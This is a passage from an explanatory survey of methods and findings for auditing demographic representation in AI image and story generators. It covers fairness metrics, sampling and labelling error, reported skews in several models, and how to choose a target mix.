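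MPR(*C*, *G*, *R*) = the largest value, over all *c* in *C*, of | average of *c* over *G* − average of *c* over *R* |

Here *G* is the distribution of generated images for one prompt, *R* is a reference population, and *C* is a set of functions that each turn an image into a number. If *c* gives 1 for a Black woman and 0 for anyone else, its average is the share of Black women. *C* might contain one such function for women, one for Black people and one for Black women. The imaginary generator, compared with a reference that has equal numbers in all four combinations, has a gap of 0 for women, 0 for Black people and 0.25 for Black women, so its score is 0.25.

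In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues use decision trees, which sort people by their attributes and assign each person +1 or −1. The depth of a tree is the number of attributes it can use. The score equals twice the largest total variation distance for any set of that many attributes, and it can be as high as 2. The imaginary generator scores 0 at depth 1. At depth 2 it scores 1, because a tree can assign +1 to White women and Black men, who make up all of the generated people but only half of the reference, and −1 to everyone else.

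Using this measure, Jung and colleagues found that correcting for a single attribute can leave imbalances in others. FairDiffusion, a method for balancing gender, reduced the average score across several occupations from 1.18 to 0.27 when they measured only gender. When they measured gender, age and race together, the score fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

Adding groups to *C* can raise the maximum but never lower it, so scores based on different collections are not comparable. More groups also require more images, because in a long enough list some group will show a large gap by chance. Jung and colleagues calculate that 27 attributes would create more than 7 billion combinations and require about as many samples as there are people on Earth. They suggest simpler collections, such as shallow trees, which capture less detail but need only a feasible number of images. The reference can also vary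 with the prompt, as it should when the prompt asks for the programmers of ENIAC, an early computer.

### Whether the result depends on how groups are drawn

The choice of which groups to count can determine whether a system is considered fair. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for programs that sharpen blurry photographs, in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They were responding to a controversy over one such program, PULSE, which had turned a blurry picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man. Unlike an open prompt, a blurry photograph shows a real person, so the sharpened image can place that person in the wrong group.

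Let *x* be the real person, *y* the blurry photograph and *x̂* the reconstruction. Jalal and colleagues define several kinds of fairness, including these:

- **Representation demographic parity:** P(*x̂* in *g* | *x* in *g*) is the same for every group *g*. Each group's members have the same chance of coming out as members of their own group.
- **Proportional representation:** P(*x̂* in *g*) = P(*x* in *g*) for every *g*. Each group has the same share of the reconstructions as of the real people.
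- **Conditional proportional representation:** P(*x̂* in *g* | *y*) = P(*x* in *g* | *y*) for every *g* and every *y*. The shares match among all the people whose blurry photographs look the same.

Whether parity holds depends on how people are grouped. Suppose a program puts 80% of White, South Asian and East Asian people in the correct group, but turns 10% of each Asian group into the other and 10% into White people. With three groups, parity holds at 80%. If the two Asian groups are combined, confusing them no longer counts as an error, so the rate for Asian people rises to 90% while the rate for White people stays at 80%, and parity fails. Jalal and colleagues prove that no program can satisfy parity under both groupings if the blurry photographs don't perfectly distinguish South Asian from East Asian people.

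Parity also conflicts with proportional representation when the program sometimes confuses a majority group with others. Suppose there are 80 dogs and 20 cats, and the program gets 10% of each wrong. Eight dogs become cats and two cats become dogs, which leaves 74 dogs and 26 cats. The error rates are equal, but the shares no longer match the original ones.

Conditional proportional representation requires a program to choose its output at random. If two-thirds of the animals behind a blur are dogs, the program has to return a dog two-thirds of the time, whereas a program that maximised accuracy would always return a dog. PULSE came close to always returning a dog in a test with 80% dogs, where it turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. Jalal and colleagues recommend posterior sampling, which draws at random from all the pictures that could have produced the blur,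 in proportion to their probability. This method satisfies the condition for every possible grouping at once, because it does not use a list of groups.

An open prompt takes the place of the blurry photograph, so the conditional version requires the right mix of responses to every prompt. This rules out Model B's all-male doctors and all-female nurses if the right mix for each is even. Unlike the photograph, "a picture of a firefighter" has no real person behind it, so the evaluator has to supply the reference mix. Here too, whether shares are equal depends on how people are grouped. A generator that draws 50% White, 25% South Asian and 25% East Asian people has equal shares of White and Asian people but unequal shares of the three groups. Shares taken from a real population don't have this problem, because the South Asian and East Asian shares add up to the Asian share.

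### Sampling error

When Zheng and colleagues had six language models each create a US chief executive 30 times, the lowest share of women for any model was 77%, or 23 out of 30. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 88% for that share. The whole range is above 50%, so even the model with the fewest women very probably produces women more than half the time for this prompt. But 30 samples are too few to rank the models reliably, because even a result of 28 women out of 30 would have an overlapping interval, from 79% to 98%.

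The interval narrows with the square root of the number of samples, so halving its width takes four times as many samples. For a share near 50%, 30 samples give a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, 100 give about 10, and 1,000 give about 3. Groups that rarely appear are even harder to measure. If a generator depicts members of some group 2% of the time, 30 samples have about a 55% chance of including none of them, so their absence is weak evidence that the generator excludes them.

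Some summary scores also depend on the number of samples. OpenAI reports how often a prompt gives more than one gender, or more than one race, across 20 resamplings. A prompt that gives 93% men would show more than one gender about 77% of the time with 20 pictures and more than 99% of the time with 100. Entropy tends to come out too low in small samples. A perfectly even generator sampled 20 times per prompt would have an average gender entropy of about 0.96 instead of 1.

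When a measure has no simple formula for its margin of error, researchers often use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new random sample from the responses they already have, allowing repeats, and recompute the score each time to see how much it varies. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* and Jung and colleagues both report this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't cover the choice of wording. Even a narrow interval for "a photo with the face of an individual" doesn't show that using "a person" instead would nearly triple the share of women.

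The margin of error also limits which conclusions an audit can support. Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for measuring the distance from an ideal mix, and "threshold fairness" for also stating how much distance is acceptable. They found that most work on image generators does not set a threshold. To check that a share is within five points of 50%, an auditor would need roughly 400 samples per prompt just to reduce the margin of error to five points.

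### Labelling error

Collecting more samples does not remove labelling errors. Suppose a labeller is right about 95% of men and 85% of women, and 900 of 1,000 pictures show men. The labeller correctly counts 855 of the men and mistakes 15 of the 100 women for men, so the measured share of men is 87% instead of the true 90%. With a million pictures, the measured share would still be 87%.

The error can also go the other way. If the true share of men were 50%, the same labeller would report 55%. At a true share of 75%, its two kinds of mistake cancel out. For any other share, it reports a figure between the true share and 75%. Labelling errors can therefore make an even generator look skewed and a very skewed one look less skewed.

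Teo and colleagues correct for this with a method called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). Let *a* be the probability that the labeller calls a man a man, and *b* the probability that it calls a woman a man. If the true share of men is *p*, the expected measured share is

measured share = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (measured share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

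In the example, the true share is (0.87 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.90. CLEAM averages the measured share over many batches, typically 30 batches of 400 images, then applies the formula to the average and to both ends of its 95% interval. Dividing by 0.80, which would be 1 for a perfect labeller, makes the interval a quarter wider.

Teo and colleagues tested CLEAM on faces from the generator StyleGAN2. The crowd workers had labeled 64.2% of these faces as women. A classifier that correctly labeled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men estimated the share of women at 61.0%. CLEAM corrected this to 63.8%, reducing the error from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true share. The least accurate of the four classifiers, which correctly labeled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, gave an estimate of only 53.2%. An auditor relying on that estimate would have thought the generator produced women and men almost equally.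 CLEAM corrected it to 63.6%.

These errors cast doubt on some earlier claims of progress. Choi and colleagues assumed a highly accurate classifier when they defined the L2 discrepancy. Their method's reported relative improvement was 2.35%. Teo and colleagues point out that this is smaller than the 4.98% error they found with the same type of classifier.

CLEAM depends on knowing the labeller's error rates. Teo and colleagues measured these on real photographs and found that they carried over well to generated faces. They might not carry over as well from portraits to images such as firefighters in helmets, where the labeller could make different mistakes for each prompt. The formula becomes unstable if *a* and *b* are close together. It can also give impossible answers, such as correcting a measured share of 97% in the example above to 102.5%. CLEAM as published handles only two categories,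 and it treats crowd workers' judgements of how a face looks as the truth.

### Counting people in text

Auditors of generated stories identify a character's group from the text. The strictest method counts only what the text states. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) used a language model to extract each main character's gender and nationality or ethnicity, instructing it to return only what the story explicitly mentioned. This worked because all of the stories in that study gave the character's gender and nationality, but many other stories don't.

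An auditor can ask for the missing details in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues used some prompts that required the model to give each character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting what these should be. They call the resulting mix "elicited" and the mix in stories written without this requirement "spontaneous". The elicited mix is easier to count, but it may not match what ordinary users see, since a model that has to name a character's religion may create a different character.

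Pronouns and titles show a character's gender in many stories that never state it. To use pronouns this way, a program has to work out which character each one refers to, a task called coreference resolution. Counting gendered words without this step is simpler, but it measures how often those words appear, not the gender of particular characters. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) takes the ratio of male to female words, using lists of about 7,000 words each. By that measure, a story about a woman with a husband and three sons might look mostly male.

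Race is harder, because English pronouns do not mark it. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, estimated it from first names in 500,000 texts, made up of 1,000 responses from each of five language models to each of 100 prompts. They relied mainly on Florida voter records, in which about 27 million people gave their own race. Each character adds a fraction to each race's count:

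fraction for a race = P(name and race) / P(name)

If 70% of the Florida voters with a certain name are White and 20% are Black, a character with that name counts as 0.7 of a White person and 0.2 of a Black person. This avoids assigning a name like Joy, which people of any race may have, entirely to its most common group. But the fractions describe only the voters. If a model gave that name to 1,000 characters who were all White, the method would still count 200 Black people. The voter records also had no category for Middle Eastern or North African people, so Shieh and colleagues could not count them from those records alone.

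All of these methods have trouble with characters whose group the text never reveals. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six language models continue 23,800 short stories about a talking animal of unstated gender. They used coreference resolution to find the animal's pronouns and checked the resulting labels against 200 stories they had labelled by hand. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. In the other 57.2%, the model used "it" or "they", or repeated the animal's name.

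Dropping the ungendered stories gives 95% masculine and 5% feminine, which is correct for the gendered stories but describes fewer than half of the total. It also hides how the models differed from people. In an earlier survey with nearly the same prompt, about 1,300 people made the animal masculine in 39.9% of stories and feminine in 13.4%. The models' masculine share of all stories was almost the same, but they wrote far fewer feminine animals and more ungendered ones. An auditor who looked only at gendered stories would see the masculine share rise from 75% for people to 95% for the models, and might conclude that the models made the animal masculine more often.

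Treating every ungendered story as a success would be just as misleading. A model could avoid gender in 98% of its stories and make the animal masculine in the rest, so readers would never meet a female character. Finkley and colleagues argue that such neutrality can contribute to erasure. Readers may also assume a gender that the text does not give, which counting pronouns cannot detect. Reporting the mapped-output rate alongside the mix at least shows what share of characters the mix leaves out.

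### What equal shares miss

A generator can draw two groups equally often and still draw one of them less well. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, propose a criterion for this kind of inequality. For each group, they measure the divergence between the model's output and a reference dataset, using a family of measures that includes Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon. The criterion requires the divergences of any two groups to differ by no more than a chosen amount, δ:

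| D(reference for group 1, output for group 1) − D(reference for group 2, output for group 2) | ≤ δ

This formula does not take shares into account, because it compares women in the output only with women in the reference, and men only with men. Vérine and colleagues prove that a model can match the reference's shares exactly and still serve one group worse than the others. In one illustration, two models have the same average divergence across two equally common groups, 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the first model, the two groups have almost equal divergences, while in the second, one group has a divergence of 0.02 and the other 1.98. However, with two groups of equal size, neither group's divergence can be more than twice the average, so a model that is nearly perfect overall cannot be very bad for either group.

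To see whether real models have this problem, Vérine and colleagues tested generators of faces and of short biographies. They first set the shares of women and men, in some cases by discarding surplus outputs. They then measured precision, roughly the share of outputs that resemble real examples, and recall, roughly the share of real examples that the outputs cover. A generator that produces one convincing woman's face over and over has high precision but low recall for women.

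For faces, the gaps between women and men were as large as 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall. For biographies, they reached 25.4 points in precision and 15.1 in recall. In most cases precision was higher for women and recall was higher for men, so the outputs depicting women were more often realistic but less varied. Across all the experiments, how well a model matched the desired shares was almost uncorrelated with how equally it served the two groups.

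Vérine and colleagues reduced these gaps by training models to improve results for whichever group currently had the worst ones. For one face generator, the gap in combined precision and recall fell from 2.2 points to 0.3. The gap narrowed partly because the better-served group's recall dropped from 91.7% to 86.6%. Whether that is fairer depends on whether one cares about the gap between groups or about how well the model serves each group.

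The criterion also uses the reference dataset as its standard of quality. If Wikipedia's biographies of women dwell on their marriages, a model that does the same will score better than one that writes about the women's work.

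## What have tests of image and text generators found?

Researchers who send the same prompt to a generator many times have found strong skews in both pictures and stories. Some generators draw nearly all men and others nearly all women, and changing a word or two of the prompt can reverse the skew. Few of these pictures and stories would look wrong to someone who saw only one.

### Pictures of one person

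In 2025, OpenAI compared 4o image generation, the image generator in its GPT-4o model, with the older DALL·E 3. Some prompts asked for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others for a group, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, with these results for gender.

| Prompts | Generator | Men | Women | Entropy | Prompts that gave both genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
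| One person | DALL·E 3 | 86% | 14% | 0.17 | 35% |
| One person | 4o image generation | 79% | 21% | 0.27 | 46% |
| Group | DALL·E 3 | 61% | 35% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Group | 4o image generation | 56% | 44% | 0.95 | 100% |

OpenAI concluded that the newer generator was less biased on all of its measures, although the generator still favoured men. OpenAI did not publish results for individual prompts, but the summary figures allow some inferences about them.

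The entropy of 0.27, against 0.74 for a 79–21 split, suggests that many one-person prompts were more lopsided than the total. If every one-person prompt had given 79% men, the chance of 20 men in a row would have been about 0.9% (0.79²⁰), so roughly 99% of the prompts would have given both genders. The last column shows that only 46% did, while the other 54% gave the same gender all 20 times. The overall share of 79% is therefore a poor guide to what any one prompt gives, because it averages over many prompts that nearly always show one gender.

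Most of the 54% of prompts that gave only one gender must have given only men. Women appeared in 21% of the pictures, so at most 21% of prompts could have given only women, which leaves at least 33% that gave only men. For DALL·E 3, the same reasoning gives a minimum of a little over half. The prompts that gave both genders were usually lopsided too. A prompt that gives one gender has an entropy of 0, so the remaining 46% must have averaged about 0.59, roughly the entropy of an 86–14 split, to bring the overall average to 0.27.

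These inferences assume that OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts and used the same number of pictures for each. A prompt that gave 20 men may not always give men, since one that gives men 95% of the time will still produce 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time. Conversely, if the labelling software mislabelled 2% of the pictures, a third of the all-male prompts would seem to include a woman.

A user who asked for one doctor and got a man would have had no reason to object. For more than half of the prompts, a user who asked 20 times would still have seen only one gender and might have noticed the pattern, but someone who asks that many times is more like an auditor than an ordinary user.

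Race depended less on the prompt. With the newer generator, 85% of one-person prompts produced people of more than one race, and the entropy was 0.36. It would have been about 0.53 if every prompt had produced the overall racial mix. Small samples account for part of the difference.

A summary score can also improve while some groups become rarer or remain absent. Between DALL·E 3 and its successor, entropy for one-person prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.36 as the share of White people fell from 90% to 67% and the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%. But the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and the shares of Southeast Asian people and of people in the darkest of OpenAI's four skin-tone categories stayed at 0%.

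### Pictures of groups

Group prompts gave a much more even mix of genders. With the newer generator, every group prompt produced both genders, and the entropy was 0.95, close to the 0.99 that a 56–44 split on every prompt would give, so the overall share probably describes most of these prompts fairly well.

OpenAI's group figures do not show how mixed each picture was, since single-gender crews can also add up to an even total.

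Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, examined the people within each group picture, but only for skin tone. They based 25 prompts on lecture topics from software engineering courses at three US universities, as an instructor might when making slides. They generated ten pictures per prompt with each of two newer models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Two people agreed on the labels for all 500 pictures. Pictures of one person mostly showed light-skinned men, while pictures of several people were generally more balanced.

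For each group picture, Entezami and colleagues recorded whether the people had different skin tones, which a user could also check from a single picture. The check is easy to pass, since a picture of five light-skinned programmers and one with medium skin counts as diverse under their three categories (light, medium and dark). For gender, they compared men with everyone else, which does not by itself show the mix within each picture.

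The contrast between images of individuals and images of groups appears in tests of different models made more than a year apart. An instructor who put one generated picture of a programmer on each slide could end up showing mostly light-skinned men, even if the same model would have drawn a mixed group when asked for a team.

### One occupation at a time

The inference about OpenAI's prompts is harder to check because the company did not publish a result for each. Gupta and Brown (2026) published results by occupation for four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. They chose ten jobs that have historically had more men and ten that have had more women. They described each job in five wordings and generated 20 pictures per wording with each version, 8,000 in all. A program called DeepFace labelled the gender of the person in each picture, and one of the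 researchers agreed with it on 48 of 50 pictures.

Men made up 76.4% of the people, close to OpenAI's 79%. But depending on the version, men were 97–100% of programmers, 94–100% of firefighters and 33–79% of librarians. In these models, at least, the overall share of about three-quarters combined jobs that were almost entirely male with others that were mixed. Neither a single picture of a male programmer nor the overall share shows this difference between jobs.

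The newest version, SD 3 Medium, produced a smaller share of men than its predecessor, SDXL (70.1% compared with 81.0%). Nearly all of the change was in the historically female jobs, where the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. The two sets of jobs supplied equal numbers of pictures, so the share of men in the historically male jobs must have fallen from about 96.5% to 95%. More than nine-tenths of the additional women therefore appeared in jobs such as nurse, teacher and receptionist, and the gap in the share of men between the two sets of jobs grew from about 31 percentage points to 50. For pilots, the share of men rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98%.

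Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of men's share across the five wordings averaged 9.6 points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest. Much of this variation could be chance. With only 20 pictures per wording, the share for a job that is half men would typically vary by about 11 points even if the wording made no difference. Chance variation is largest near an even split, so the version that moved several jobs closer to one would look more sensitive even if wording affected it no more than the others.

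### What "a person" looks like

When a prompt names a job, a skew in the pictures could come from the job or from how the generator depicts people in general. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested prompts that name no job. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", adding the word "photorealistic" each time. Each model produced 400 pictures per prompt, 3,200 in total, and DeepFace labelled the people's apparent gender, race and age.

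| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four prompts | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Women made up 61.5% of the people in the two models' pictures combined, but that figure doesn't describe either model well. The average for GPT Image 1.5 is not a much better summary, because the share of women varied by prompt from about three in 400 pictures to nearly three-quarters. Teo and colleagues found a much narrower range for similar wordings in Stable Diffusion.

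DeepFace makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain these results. A tendency to label everyone a man could have produced the figures for "a human being" in GPT Image 1.5, but DeepFace labelled 99% of Gemini's pictures of "a person" as women.

The two models' results were much closer on race. DeepFace classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT Image 1.5's as White. The figure for one-person prompts in the OpenAI test was 67%, but that test used different models, prompts and methods, so the two results do not show that OpenAI's later model is less diverse. Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 also drew mostly young adults, with average estimated ages of 26.5 and 31.7.

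Gemini's people had darker measured skin on average than GPT Image 1.5's, yet DeepFace classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black, compared with 38 of GPT Image 1.5's. On the ten-point Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, GPT Image 1.5's people averaged about 3.5, while Gemini's averages ranged from 4.2 to 5.1 depending on the prompt. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush or other warm-toned make-up, which would have affected the skin measurement. Gemini drew far more women, so make-up may explain part of the difference in measured skin tone.

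Users could notice skews this strong without an audit if they generated several pictures. Someone who asked GPT Image 1.5 for ten pictures of "a human being" would have had about a 92% chance of seeing no women. But people usually stop once they have a good picture, and a realistic portrait of one White man is a good picture of a human being, so they may not notice the skew.

### Stories about talking animals

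Text generators can leave out a character's gender, an option that image generators mostly lack. Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington examined how six language models use this option by collecting 23,800 animal stories. In each prompt, an animal said it had to go somewhere, and the model added up to three sentences. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. They ran each combination 50 times per model.

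The human comparisons come from *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project by The Pudding. Melanie Walsh, one of the University of Washington researchers, also worked on it. The project recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books and ran the survey mentioned earlier, in which people completed nearly the same story.

| Source | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or ungendered | Feminine share of gendered characters |
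|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 32% |
| People's stories | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | Under 1% |

Female animals were less common in every model's stories than in the books or the people's stories. More than half of the few that appeared were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, only eight had a female bear.

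The comparison with books is inexact. A three-sentence story can easily keep a character neutral by avoiding pronouns, which is very hard to do in a whole book. The Pudding also counted every important animal in a book, while the models' figures cover only the lead. The last column of the table removes the difference in neutral characters but not the difference between leads and supporting characters.

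The people's stories are a closer match, though the participants were readers who volunteered for a chance to win merchandise, and they saw only the river version of the story. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine and 31.6% masculine, so people wrote female animals nearly five times as often as the models did. Finkley and colleagues give a ratio of six, which uses the models' stories from all four settings. The conclusion is the same either way, but when only river stories are compared, the models also wrote fewer male animals than people did.

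In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies have nearly erased female animals by using neutral language to avoid gender bias. That may be part of the reason, but the six models show no clear link between how neutral their language was and how few female animals they wrote. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, yet when it chose a gender, it chose feminine almost as often as people did. Mistral Medium 3.1, the second most neutral, wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, and GPT-5.1, the least neutral, also wrote very few. Something besides neutral language must keep female animals out of most of these models' stories.

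The researchers chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not adjusted their models for animal stories, though they probably had for stories about doctors or flight attendants. If so, the neutral language may be a side effect of training aimed at stories about people. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing how the companies trained the models.

No single story in the set would trouble a parent. An "it" for a bird or a "he" for a bear is ordinary English, and the prompts did not mention children or ask for any particular kind of hero. But if a parent generated one such story every night for a month, with the same mix of animals and models as in the study, the chance that none of them had a female lead would be about 51%, compared with about 1% for stories by the survey's participants.

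### Stories about people of unequal standing

The animal stories were too short to show much beyond the lead character's gender. A story with two people can also show which of them has the higher standing. Shieh and colleagues designed their 500,000 stories to show this difference in standing, and generated them with five leading language models of 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

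The researchers wrote prompts in pairs for 50 everyday situations at school, at work and in personal relationships. In one pair, the first prompt is for a story about an American student who excels in science class, and the second is for a story about a star student who mentors a struggling one. Neither prompt gives anyone's race or gender, so the model's output determines which groups are shown excelling, struggling, helping or being helped.

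In stories where no character had power over another, minority groups were underrepresented relative to their share of the US population, in the worst cases by a factor of around 100. They appeared more often in stories where one character did have power over another, but usually in the lower position, as the struggling student, the patient or the friend who borrows money. Claude 2.0 gave the name Juan to a struggling student 1,380 times and to a star student once.

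That ratio is imprecise, since one more star student named Juan would have halved it, but the pattern is clear. Claude wrote 15,000 stories in which a star student helps a struggling one, 1,000 for each of 15 school subjects, and the struggling student was named Juan in roughly one in 11. Counting names also avoids a weakness in the study's estimates of race, because it requires no assumption about the race of people with a given name.

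Each of those stories could pass a careful reading, because some students called Juan do struggle in science and a kind classmate helping one is a pleasant subject. A teacher who generated 30 stories would get about three with a struggling Juan and almost certainly none with a star student of that name, a difference that an attentive teacher might notice.

An auditor who counted all the characters together would probably miss this, because Juan's 1,381 appearances would count as evidence that Claude included Latino students. Pooling different prompts causes the same problem, but here it arises within a single prompt. The two roles in a story can have very different mixes of students, so an auditor has to count the star students and the struggling students separately.

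The word "American" in the prompts may have affected who appeared. Balestri cites Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that a family of models linking pictures with text associates American identity with being White. If language models do the same, including the word would have produced more White characters. That could explain some of the missing minority leads, but not the difference between stars and strugglers, because both kinds of prompt include "American". Developers have replaced all five models since 2023, so the study does not show how current models assign these roles.

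### Comparing pictures with stories

GPT-4o's results varied widely across several of these tests. As an image generator, it drew men 79% of the time for prompts about one person. Chen and colleagues found that in its stories about people in 106 occupations, the median share of men across occupations was below 20%, compared with 47% in US employment statistics. In the animal stories, it wrote 14 male animals for every female one.

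These results show that a finding about one kind of output is a poor guide to another, even within one model. A company that found many women in its model's workplace stories could not assume that the same model would draw women or write about a female bear. The results cannot show that pictures in general favour men or that stories favour women, because the prompts differed between the tests and the versions of GPT-4o may have too.

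Tests of image generators can classify nearly everyone in the pictures. Balestri's software found a face in all 3,200 pictures, whereas 57% of the talking animals had no gender that a reader could identify. But these picture labels record only appearance. A portrait seldom reveals a person's religion or sexual orientation, while a story often mentions them in passing. Shieh and colleagues, for example, could count same-sex couples from the words used for each partner in the stories.

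Relationships are also easier to count in stories than in pictures. A program can identify the star student and the struggling student from a story's wording, but telling who is in charge in a picture of two people requires judging their pose, clothing and position. The picture tests by OpenAI, Gupta and Brown, and Balestri counted which people appeared but did not score how respectfully the pictures portrayed them.

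The text studies are also limited because many stories never describe a character's appearance, so readers may imagine someone quite different from the person an auditor counts. Unlike viewers of a generated portrait, who all see the same face, readers of the same story about a surgeon named Joy can picture women of different races.

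## What should the mix be compared with?

Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to invent US chief executives, and 77% to 100% of each model's characters were women. Even the lowest share is 44 percentage points above women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%) and about 27 points above both their share of US residents (49.8%) and an equal split (50%). An evaluator who thinks no particular mix is required would find nothing wrong with any of the six models.

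Someone must choose a target mix before a population criterion can be used to judge the responses. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. Neither the prompt nor the responses determine the target, and the formulas for the distance between two mixes work with any target.

The usual definitions of fairness in machine learning don't settle the question either. Zheng and colleagues go through 13 of them. Demographic parity, for example, compares how often a system accepts people from different groups, so the applicants' groups must be known before the decision. Equalized odds also requires a true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. When a model invents a chief executive, there is no applicant whose group was already known and no true outcome.

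### Four choices behind a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator must make and defend four choices before treating any set of figures as a target. An evaluator who can't defend all four should report no target.

The evaluator first decides what the responses distribute and for what purpose. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the responses distribute the possibility of appearing in a role in the present-day public world. Responses meant to simulate a company's staff would serve a different purpose and could need a different target.

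The next choice is whose representation counts. Census figures describe people who live in a place, while employment figures describe people who already hold a job there. Zheng and colleagues use residents as the comparison. They read "a CEO in the United States" as a request for someone from US society, and they treat the job as a detail about the character that doesn't change which population the character comes from. They present this as a premise that others may reject.

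The evaluator then has to divide the shares among those people. Zheng and colleagues give every resident the same weight, because they know of no defended reason to give some residents more. This leads to a simple formula:

target share of a group = residents in the group / all residents

The result is the same for chief executives, nurses and cleaners, because the job does not appear in the formula.

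Finally, the evaluator chooses the data. Zheng and colleagues' US figures for sexual orientation come from a survey of adults, but the residents they mean to represent include children. A poor source makes the target inaccurate, but it isn't an argument against counting residents.

Even with a well-defended target, concluding that a gap is unfair requires assuming that an unfair mix is one that differs from the right target, and that the calculated score is close to the true difference. The score could be misleading because the sample is small, the census measures the relevant public badly, or there is a better target that nobody has considered. Collecting more responses fixes only the sample size. Zheng and colleagues therefore report distances from their target without claiming to have measured unfairness.

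### How much the choice changes the score

Zheng and colleagues built a test called AP-Bench around their population target. It contains 51,840 short stories and character sketches by six models, set in 12 places and covering six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner. The main results come from the prompts that required demographic details, since the models rarely mentioned race, religion or sexual orientation unless asked.

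The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (on a scale from 0 to 1), averaged over race, religion and sexual orientation. It ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. A model that matched the targets would score at most about 0.033 from sampling error alone.

Sexual orientation had the largest divergences, from 0.776 to 0.933. In the six places with usable data, 94% to 98% of people are heterosexual, so divergences this large are possible only if, on average, fewer than a quarter of each model's characters were heterosexual. This may be partly due to the prompt. Fiction writers seldom state that a character is straight, so telling a model to state an orientation may make it more likely to write a character who is not.

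Zheng and colleagues then rescored the same responses against equal shares for every category. The score for a single test cell (one attribute for one role in one place and format) changed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. The changes were smallest for race and largest for sexual orientation. Some cells moved closer to the comparator and others further away, so the models' overall scores fell much less, to between 0.462 and 0.558.

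Changing the comparator could also change whether a cell passed. Zheng and colleagues tried pass marks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and found that between 12.8% and 40.0% of cells, weighted as in the overall score, passed with one comparator and failed with the other. All six models came closest to a blend of roughly two-thirds equal shares and one-third population shares, but Zheng and colleagues do not defend that blend as a target.

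### Equal shares for every group

Equal shares have the advantage that no group is the default and none is too small to appear. They also need no statistics, which helps with prompts such as "a happy person", for which no reliable figures exist. For gender, they are almost the same as population shares.

*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) argues for equal shares of women and men, especially in well-paid jobs and leadership, because the two groups are about the same size. For other attributes, equal shares differ greatly from population shares. The paper does not extend its argument to gay and straight couples or to transgender and cisgender people, because equal rights do not require equal numbers.

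Zheng and colleagues object that giving every category an equal share gives people unequal weight. The US census figures they use have eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would get 12.5% of the characters. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of the population, and non-Hispanic White people are 57.84%. Each Pacific Islander would therefore count about 300 times as much as each non-Hispanic White person.

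A defender of equal shares could reply that pictures are not goods to be divided among individuals. If the harm is that viewers never see a group in a role, it depends on how often the group appears, not on the group's size. That is a reason to show small groups more often than their population share, but not a reason to choose 12.5% over 3%.

### The people who live in a place

Population shares treat people equally and, unlike equal shares, don't depend on how people are grouped. But many prompts don't name a place. For "a picture of a firefighter", the mix could be compared with the population of the world, the user's country or the developer's country, and these would give very different mixes.

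Small groups also appear rarely in a mix that matches the population. American Indians and Alaska Natives are 0.68% of the US population in Zheng and colleagues' figures, so a generator that matched this share would have about a 50% chance of including none of them in 100 pictures.

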